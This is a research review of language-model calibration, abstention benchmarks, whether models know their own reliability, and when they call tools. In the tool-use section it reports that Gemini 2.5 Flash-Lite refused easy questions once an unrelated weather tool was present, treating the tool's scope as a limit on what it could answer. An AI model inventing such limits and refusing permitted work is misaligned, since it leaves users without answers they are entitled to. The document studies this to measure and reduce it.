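The influential paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Models could also judge fairly well whether their own answers to open questions were true, and they did better when they saw several of their own samples before judging one. Models were also trained to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

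Most of these models had only been trained to predict text. That training directly rewards accurate probabilities, because a model that puts 90% on the next token when it should put 60% predicts less well. The later training that makes a model a helpful assistant rewards other things. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after this later stage on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The model's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074, or from under one percentage point to about seven.

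That damage may be less serious than it sounds. Kadavath and colleagues found similar miscalibration in a model trained on human feedback and could mostly correct it with a single temperature adjustment. Such an adjustment doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the ranking must already have been decent. The two ECE figures for GPT-4 don't show whether its ranking was also decent.

Later work partly changed the advice. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, percentages stated in words were usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. Stated percentages can still be poorly calibrated, though, and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that they were generally much too high. Yax and colleagues summarize the earlier research as showing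 that models' confidence corresponds poorly to their performance and that further training, covered in a later section, can improve it a lot.

### Knowing when to stay silent: AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks skip the percentages and look at whether a model declines to answer what it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of each, the net score is

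100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

This is the last section's scoring rule with L = 1, so answering pays whenever the model's chance of being right is above 50%. (A partly correct answer scores nothing.)

The second measure, the hallucination rate, is

i/(p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong, which can be very different. A model that refuses all 6,000 questions gives no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 0/6,000 = 0, the best possible. Its net score is also 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

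When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8. By 1 November 2026, the best was 54, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table breaks down scores like these. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, so they have some rounding error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right, of right and wrong answers |
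|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *November 2025 questions* | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 54% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| *v1.1 questions* | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 76% |

The hallucination rate can reveal little by itself. GPT-5's rate was three times as high as Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but the answers the two models gave were about equally likely to be right. Haiku declined to answer far more often, and it also answered far fewer questions correctly.

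The newer pair differ in the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the page but gave a wrong answer to roughly seven in ten of the questions it couldn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had somewhat lower accuracy but mostly declined to answer the questions it couldn't get right. With L = 1, their scores are 8 points apart. If each wrong answer cancelled four right ones, as in the last section, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 points per 100 questions and Claude Fable 5.1 about −20. That comparison may be a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty.

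The lowest hallucination rate in November 2026 was 4%, from another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have been much above 46. Since it gave so few wrong answers, it got no more than about 48% of the questions right. It is a very good model to pair with a search engine because it rarely guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but its hallucination rate is low partly because it declines many questions.

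The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different sets of questions. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions don't explain the rise from 4.8 to 54. Memorisation doesn't explain it either, because Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions across 86 models.

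A large part of the rise seems to come from greater knowledge rather than better decisions about when to answer. If Gemini 4 Carbon had had the same 48% hallucination rate as Claude Opus 4.1, it would still have scored about 39.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

In Humanity's Last Exam, models answer 2,500 expert-written questions and give a confidence percentage with each answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made the benchmark because older tests such as MMLU had become too easy for the leading models. It measures calibration by root-mean-square error. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that when the benchmark came out in early 2025, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%, so they were almost always wrong but highly confident.

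In late November 2026, errors among the leading entries ranged from 20% to 51%. Four of those models also appear in a table in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the source of the first two columns below. The other two columns are estimates, explained after the table.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate average confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
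| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46% | 51% | 97% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44% | 38% | 82% | 29% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41% | 50% | 91% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36% | 47% | 83% | 32% |

When a model is overconfident almost everywhere, its calibration error is close to its average confidence minus its accuracy. For the four OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested on this benchmark, the two numbers were within about three points of each other. If that still holds, adding accuracy and calibration error gives a rough estimate of average confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate is around 97%, higher than the 93% that Han and colleagues measured for o1, a model from December 2024. Gemini's calibration error is still 32 points lower than o1's because it gets 46% of the questions right, while o1 got 8%. The improvement therefore seems to come from higher accuracy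 rather than lower confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 do seem to have become slightly less confident.

For the last column, Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and computed the error again. For o1, the error fell from 83% to 45%, so random numbers were far better calibrated than the model. For o3, the error went from 34% to 36%, which is not a significant difference. o3's confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale, and its accuracy was not visibly higher where its confidence was higher, so OpenAI's newer model was not the breakthrough it had appeared to be.

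For a model with accuracy a, the expected error of random confidence is about

√(1/12 + (a − ½)²).

This is a few points higher than the figures Han and colleagues got, which favours the models. All four models in the table still do worse than random numbers would. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, one entry with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20% does clearly better than random numbers, but the most accurate entry, with 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%, does not.

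A confidence score can be worse than random on this measure and still be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro could be like model B in the last section, which had poor calibration but perfect discrimination. The leaderboard doesn't report discrimination, so we can't tell from it whether these models are like model B or like o3.

The way the benchmark's questions were chosen also raises models' calibration error. It includes only questions that several leading models got wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, answered no better than chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 70% confidence on 1,000 questions would get about 300 of them wrong. If a benchmark kept only those 300, the model's calibration error on it would be 70%. This effect was strongest for the models used in the filtering and should be weaker for newer ones, which don't make all the same mistakes. The 80% figure therefore doesn't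 estimate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions, and on GSM8k, o1 had an error of only 4%.

The other difficulty is wrong answers in the answer key. According to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the key is wrong, a model that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident. Those subjects make up 18% of the benchmark, so this could add about five points to a model's error, too little to explain an error of 40 or 50 points.

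### Does written reasoning help?

There are good reasons to expect that reasoning at length would improve a model's calibration. A model that works out 347 × 28 in two ways, once as 20 × 347 + 8 × 347 and once as 350 × 28 − 3 × 28, gets 9,716 both times, which is a reason for confidence. If the two results differ, at least one of them is wrong. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when the researchers removed the parts where a model tried another approach or backtracked.

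*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The reasoning models it tested were usually overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and longer reasoning made this worse. Having the models review their reasoning in a separate step improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That is also plausible, because once a model has made a slip such as Qwen3-8B's 4,858, every later line follows from it and the finished work looks just like a correct solution. A model that rereads its work and finds no contradiction may well become more confident than it was at the start.

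The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with other models, while Mei and colleagues' finding about longer reasoning comes from comparing the same models at different reasoning lengths. Reasoning may make a model's confidence more accurate up to a point, then less accurate. Checking for alternatives probably helps more than just adding steps.

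The 2026 figures for Humanity's Last Exam are mixed in the same way. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Instruct, a 2025 model that answers without long reasoning, had an accuracy of 5% and a calibration error of 82%. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, which can reason at length, had an accuracy of 24% and a calibration error of 67%. Calibration error fell by 15 points, but accuracy rose by about 20, so the newer model's average confidence was probably no lower. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reason at length and have similar accuracy, yet their calibration errors are 13 points apart. That difference must come from something other than reasoning, most likely how each company trained its model.

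A fairer experiment would hold the answers fixed, because reasoning usually makes a model right more often, and on a hard benchmark that lowers its calibration error even if it states 95% confidence every time. A researcher could have the model rate its confidence in each finished answer, once immediately and once after reasoning, and compare the calibration and AUROC of the two sets of ratings. If reasoning only made the model more confident in everything, its ratings would rise for right and wrong answers alike, and the AUROC would stay about the same.

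## Does a model's confidence reflect its own reliability or only how hard the question looks?

A model can rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct fairly well without using any information about its own workings. If its confidence is low on twelve-digit products and high on capital cities, it will have a good AUROC, but a person who had never used the model could have ranked those questions the same way. The source of the confidence matters for hand-offs because it determines whether the ranking will hold on new subjects and whether it will flag mistakes the model makes every time.

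There are three rival explanations of a model's confidence. The privileged access explanation is that the model has information about whether its own answer is right that no outsider has. The recognition explanation is that the model has learned which kinds of question usually get wrong answers, much as a teacher can pick out the hard questions on an exam before anyone takes it. The consistency explanation is that confidence reflects only how concentrated the model's answers are, so it is high whenever the model would repeatedly give the same answer, right or wrong.

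| Source of confidence | On a new subject | On a mistake the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Still follows accuracy | Low |
| Recognition | Unreliable until the model has a record there | Low only if that kind of question has a bad record |
| Consistency | Still follows consistency | High |

The consistency of a model's answers reflects the model's own state, so someone who sees only the question can't observe it. But consistency is evidence that an answer is right only because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right.

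### What models learn when they learn confidence

The experiment by Yax and colleagues, which the last section mentioned, comes closest to separating these explanations. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers could then calculate two numbers exactly from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it puts on the right option. Its consistency is

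1 − H/ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy from the last section, taken over the options' probabilities. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option.

Suppose a model puts 0.95 on one wrong option of four, 0.02 on the right one, and 0.02 and 0.01 on the other two. The entropy H is about 0.25 and its maximum, ln 4, is about 1.39, so the model's consistency (1 − H/ln 4) is about 0.82, while its accuracy is 0.02. If the 0.95 and the right option's 0.02 were swapped, accuracy would be 0.95 and consistency would still be 0.82. A model whose confidence depended only on consistency would be equally confident in both cases.

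If that confidence were 82% and the only alternative were to abstain, the model would answer, because the threshold is 80% when a mistake loses four points. In the first case it would lose 3.9 points on average. If it could ask the person from the earlier examples, it would, since 82% is just under the 85% threshold. But if the model were slightly more consistent in its mistake, with 97% on the wrong option and 1% on each of the others, its consistency would be 88% and it would answer.

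Yax and colleagues first asked their ten models to state their confidence as a percentage before each question. These percentages barely tracked accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. They then trained each model, together with a probe on its last layer, to predict its own accuracy. On held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73. Some of the rise may come from reading confidence from a probe instead of a stated percentage, since the researchers introduced the probe and the training together.

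The trained confidence followed different things in different subjects. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on held-out medical topics, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was much too high on many of the questions where it reliably picked a wrong option and so had accuracy close to zero. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the score for guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

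On arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. This seems to be because the test questions were similar to the training questions. The held-back arithmetic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training questions included multiplication by longer numbers as well as one-digit addition and subtraction. How often a model gets a product right probably depends largely on the length of the numbers, which is visible in the question. The held-back medical topics, such as ophthalmology, had less in common with the other medical topics.

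Two further results support this. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence went back to following consistency when the test was on science or medicine. Across all test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the questions became less like the training questions, although the correlation was 0.49, so there were many exceptions.

Confidence came to follow the model's consistency early in training. On science and medicine, the model later learned how accurate it was on individual training questions, but that knowledge didn't carry over to the held-back topics. Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge and the later learning to third-person knowledge, since an observer could also learn the model's record on familiar questions.

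The researchers retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network, because a probe at the last layer, which produces the model's option probabilities, may simply have copied them. Confidence still followed consistency, but its close match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

Recognition explains the most impressive result, the 0.99, while consistency explains what carries over to new subjects. The models were small and compressed to save memory, and a model that reasons at length could catch a mistake that a single pass would miss. Consistency is still useful, since a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is much better than 0.04, but most of the harm comes from answers that are both consistent and wrong.

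### Could another model predict the errors just as well?

To test whether a model has privileged access to its own reliability, researchers usually train it to predict which questions it will answer correctly, then train a second model to predict the first model's results from the same evidence. If the first model's internal state adds useful information, the first model should predict more accurately.

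*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does, using Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on questions from MMLU. Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about the same, which weakens both figures as evidence. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers.

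Their stronger evidence comes from training one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight different models. It ranked Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's graded answers. It was trained on more graded answers in total, which may explain part of its lead. But it also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it was not trained on, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

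The predictor transferred less well to new subjects than to new models. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia (both had an AUROC of about 0.90), but its calibration error was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for the one trained on trivia. Adjusting its scores with 5% of the trivia data cut the error to 3.1%. An operator can therefore reuse the predictor on a new subject, but needs some graded answers from that subject before choosing a threshold.

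Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like this can hide privileged access. Pairs of the three models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe on one model can therefore predict another's success by detecting its own model's success. To remove this shortcut, they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

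On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations did better than an outside probe, meaning one on another model's activations, in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and perfect ranking. The model's own probe had no advantage on maths, and outside probes were often better on one set of school problems.

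That difference is plausible. Whether a model can name someone's birthplace depends on what it happened to memorise, while the difficulty of a multiplication is mostly visible in the problem. The factual advantage was also absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a memory. (The known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be part of such a signal, though they respond to familiar names even when the model lacks the fact.)

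The test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Once the researchers keep only the disagreements, any clue the probe has learned from its own model's success misleads it. The 5% advantage may therefore overstate how much a model's own state would help on ordinary questions, where the advantage mostly vanished.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a related test on behaviour rather than correctness, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own responses. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Any privileged access that models of this size have to their own behaviour seems to be narrow and weak.

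### Tests in which models must act

A model asked for its confidence as a percentage may just imitate how people talk about confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided this by borrowing a method from animal research, in which an animal shows uncertainty by declining a test. In his Delegate Game, a model first sees examples of how often a teammate is right. It then answers each question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong to the teammate.

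He then removed the effect of clues that any reader could use, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across four question sets and 17 model versions released up to August 2025, the remaining correlation between being right and choosing to answer was at most 0.3. The remaining correlation between the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities and choosing to answer reached nearly 0.5. The two figures come from different sets of models, but the pattern of decisions following the model's uncertainty more closely than its correctness fits what Yax and colleagues found.

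The visible clues often predicted delegation as well as or better than the internal signals did, but models sometimes misused them. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the clues that had a significant effect on delegation shifted it in the wrong direction, so that models delegated more on questions they were better at or less on questions they were worse at.

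Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever achieved a higher team score than the better of the two players would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. According to an interim report on the experiments, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little.

A second game tested whether models could predict their own answers. Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. The model therefore had to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than when he told them the first answer had been lost, but even the best did so only half as often as they should have. This ability didn't correlate with skill at delegating, so predicting one's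 answer may be a separate skill from knowing whether one can answer.

Training can improve such choices. The version of Qwen3-4B that Yang and colleagues trained in the earlier example did slightly worse than it would have by attempting every maths problem. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct choice, did better than that and chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

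To check that these models weren't just recognising hard problems, Yang and colleagues gave 722 programming problems to the models, which had trained only on maths or science. They measured each model's success rate on each problem over 32 attempts, and did the same for OLMoE, an unrelated model. A model's choice to solve a problem had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate after controlling for its own.

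Swapping the models' policies for deciding which problems to attempt had a similar effect. With its own policy, Qwen3-1.7B attempted a share of problems within 0.3 percentage points of the share it could solve. With the policy trained for the larger Qwen3-8B, the share it attempted was 11 points too high.

This is good evidence that the choices depend on the particular model, but it isn't yet evidence of privileged access. Yang and colleagues didn't train a different model on Qwen's record and compare its predictions with Qwen's, as Xiao and colleagues did in their test. A model that could detect its own consistency would also make choices specific to itself. The distinction may not matter much to an operator on average, since a system combining Qwen3-4B with a much larger model reached 80% accuracy using the trained choices, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were sent to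 the larger model at random.

The percentages that models state without such training may also reflect how committed they are to their answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was about as large in models that reason at length.

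This would happen in any model that simply withholds every answer below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain, in four models that answered without long reasoning. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it barely predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities already reflect much of a model's consistency, so consistency can't be the whole explanation either. Part of a model's stated confidence seems to reflect only its readiness to commit to an answer.

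### Mistakes the model makes every time

The explanations differ most on confident, repeated mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a mistake as repeated if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer mistakes that varied from sample to sample, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Repeated mistakes may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

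The table shows how well several methods distinguish each kind of mistake from correct answers, measured by AUROC across four models and two sets of factual questions.

| Method | Varying mistakes | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| "Is this answer true?" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
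| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Agreement among samples was the best training-free method for detecting mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but it was close to chance at detecting repeated ones. It often scored below 0.5 on repeated mistakes because they are, by definition, the same in every sample, while some right answers vary.

The probe did much better, which is evidence against the idea that consistency is the only signal inside a model. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors from its own internal state, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. That is probably too pessimistic for a probe trained on graded answers to similar questions. But the probe may have learned only which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and its AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers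 trained it on trivia and tested it on science, or the other way round.

Asking a model to recheck its own answers is a poor way to correct its mistakes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model tended to approve its own wrong answers but could reject wrong answers from elsewhere. It changed 99% of those that were unrelated to the question but 75% of those that were plausible, and a mistake the model repeats is the answer it finds most plausible.

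A different model is more useful because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and the best combination of the two models' probes gave no weight to the smaller model's probe.

How an operator should decide when to trust a model depends on which explanation holds for the questions at hand. If the model's confidence only reflects how hard a question looks, as seems to be the case in arithmetic, the operator can instead use a record of how often the model gets products of each length right, updated for each new model and subject. For factual questions, the model's activations may add a little information that no outsider can see. Inconsistent answers across samples are a good reason to hand over a question, because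 they suggest the model is guessing. But checking for consistency won't catch a mistake the model repeats, even with a higher threshold or more samples.

Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is asked each of 100 questions, and gets 90 of them right. If a right answer earns one point, a mistake loses four, and a question sent to a person earns a quarter point, then answering them all scores 50 and sending them all to the person scores 25. No threshold on consistency can beat 50, because it treats all 100 questions alike. Now suppose a second model disagrees with nine of the ten wrong answers and, mistakenly, with nine of the right ones. Sending those 18 questions to the person and keeping the first model's other answers scores 81.5, so the second model is worth using if the penalty for running it is less than about 0.3 points per question.

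The nine in ten figure is an assumption, though the 9.6% overlap makes it reasonable for those two models. It would be too optimistic for questions where both models had learned the same popular misconception, and those questions need a search or a person who knows the subject. A calculator is enough for 347 × 28, because its answer doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

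## How often do models call tools they do not need, or skip ones they do?

A model over-delegates when it calls a tool for a question it would have answered reliably by itself, and under-delegates when it answers a question it should have handed off. To count either error, researchers first have to decide which questions the model can answer reliably without help.

Three papers use very different thresholds for deciding when a model needs a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each question ten times without tools, and calls a tool necessary if any attempt is wrong. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) allows eight attempts and calls a question simple if at least half are right. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026), the source of the contrast between 2 +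 2 and 347 × 28, counts a question as within the model's competence if one attempt in five succeeds.

If attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, the model passes the ten-attempt test with probability p¹⁰ and the five-attempt test with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The table shows how often a question would count as one the model can answer alone.

| Chance of being right on one attempt | Cheng and colleagues (10 of 10) | Zeng and colleagues (at least 4 of 8) | Kumar and colleagues (at least 1 of 5) |
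|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.1% | 6% | 67% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 83% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the same tool call is almost always necessary by one definition and almost always needless by another. The number of attempts matters too. When Cheng and colleagues increased the attempts from five to 15 with the same models, the share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator rose from 26.2% to 34.7%.

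None of these definitions accounts for the penalty for a mistake or for using the tool. With the point values used earlier, a model should use a calculator unless its own chance of being right is at least 99.7%, so many calls that Zeng and colleagues count as overuse would be worth making. The ten-attempt test comes closest to that threshold, but it would be too strict if the only help were asking a person, which loses half a point. By that test, four small open models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, both making calls they didn't need and skipping ones they did.

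Another approach is to write questions that clearly need a tool or clearly don't. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, built 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. In some, the tool returns a value that the model couldn't guess, while in others the model has the same tools but should answer directly. The best of 19 models used its tools properly on 86.33% of tasks. Most models rarely made needless calls, but the Llama 3.1 models called a tool almost regardless of the question. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, were 89 percentage points apart on the tasks that needed no tool.

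Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) found in *SMARTCAL* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 misused a tool in over 20% of their reasoning steps on a set of factual questions.

### Calls on easy and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of easy and hard questions. They tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and most of them also on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They sorted the problems into simple and complex for each model, then gave the model a Python interpreter and let it choose whether to run code. These are the group averages on GSM8K.

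| Models | Calls per simple problem | Accuracy on simple problems, without and with the tool | Calls per complex problem | Accuracy on complex problems, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models, such as GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 93.2%, 86.4% | 0.58 | 16.4%, 46.0% |
| Four models trained to use tools | 1.42 | 93.2%, 89.9% | 1.57 | 18.3%, 29.1% |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | 95.8%, 81.3% | 0.93 | 14.1%, 15.6% |

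A model that chose well would call the interpreter much more often on complex problems than on simple ones. On average, these models made only 0.05 to 0.15 more calls, and ReTool-32B, which had been trained to use tools, made slightly fewer on complex problems (2.90) than on simple ones (3.09).

Zeng and colleagues wrote about overuse, but underuse is also common in their results. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.20 calls per complex problem, so it made no call in at least 80% of its attempts at these problems, which it usually got wrong. GLM-4.6, another frontier model, made no call in at least 90%. Some of those omissions may be reasonable, since running code can't fix a misread question or a wrong answer key.

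A second experiment measured each model's ability more finely, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Qwen3-8B averaged about 2.2 tool calls even on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without tools. On problems it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call. Gemini 3 also often skipped the tool on the problems it did worst on.

Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per simple problem in the first experiment, roughly a quarter of its rate in the second, although most of the problems in both came from GSM8K. Call rates evidently depend a lot on details of the set-up, so comparing easy and hard problems is more informative than any single rate.

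Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the question. On the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard where every available tool is irrelevant, Zeng and colleagues found that leading models made a call 19.8% of the time and open models 37.5%.

### Does having a tool make easy questions harder?

Zeng and colleagues report that tools lowered accuracy on simple GSM8K problems by 3.3 to 14.5 points on average, depending on the group of models. But they used the same eight attempts to sort the problems by difficulty and to score the models without tools, which would make later scores on simple problems fall even if the tool did nothing.

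A problem that a model gets right 60% of the time counts as simple if at least four of the eight attempts happen to succeed, in which case the recorded score averages 66%. Eight new attempts without a tool would average 60%, an apparent loss of six points. If fewer than four of the first eight attempts succeed, the same problem counts as complex with an average recorded score of 33%, and new attempts without a tool would appear to gain 27 points.

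Averages over the whole set don't have this bias, because they include every problem, however the first attempts went. The paper gives enough figures to calculate them for 15 of the models on GSM8K. Thirteen of the 15 still scored lower with the tool, and the median change was a loss of about four points. GPT-5.2 fell from 95.3% to 91.5%. Gemini 3 fell only 2.2 points, from 85.2% to 83.0%, compared with 11.5 points on its simple problems alone. These averages include any real gains on hard problems, so they probably understate the harm on easy ones.

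The second experiment also supports the claim. With 1,024 attempts, luck barely affects how the problems are sorted, and Qwen3-8B still did worse with the interpreter on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time without it.

The two models that improved were SimpleTIR-7B, which gained ten points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from 36% to 70%. SimpleTIR-7B's training discards attempts that contain a turn with neither code nor a final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's initial 36% on school word problems is implausibly low for a commercial model from late 2025, so the prompt or the way the researchers extracted answers may have affected some of these results.

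By the same calculation, all four models trained to use tools did better on the AIME problems with the interpreter, by 4 to 23 points, while all six frontier models did worse. The sizes of these changes are very uncertain because there were at most 60 problems per model.

Even where accuracy did fall, the calls can't be the whole reason. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on simple GSM8K problems while making only 0.10 calls per problem. At most one attempt in ten included a call, so those calls would have had to turn more than 40% of the answers they touched from right to wrong. DeepSeek-R1 lost 24 points on simple AIME problems with 0.13 calls per problem. If every one of those calls had ruined a correct answer, they would explain 13 points. (It had only 13 simple AIME problems, and the sorting bias may account for a few points more.)

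In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether just having a tool available changes a model's answers. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and asked each one with and without a tool from the same subject that couldn't answer it. For example, one question asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, and the tool looked up current weather. They scored all 500 questions both times, so sorting the questions couldn't bias the result.

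| Model | Right without the tool | Right with the tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Flash-Lite lost 76 points while calling the tool in fewer than 8% of cases. On one question, it correctly answered "anemometer" without the tool, but when a weather tool was available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Flash-Lite would have scored extremely well on a test that only measured whether models avoid needless calls.

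A short instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge recovered most of the lost answers. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 38.0% to 83.6%. But the instruction also made some models skip tools they needed. On questions written to require the tool, GPT-OSS 20B called it 94.4% of the time without the instruction and 72.4% with it.

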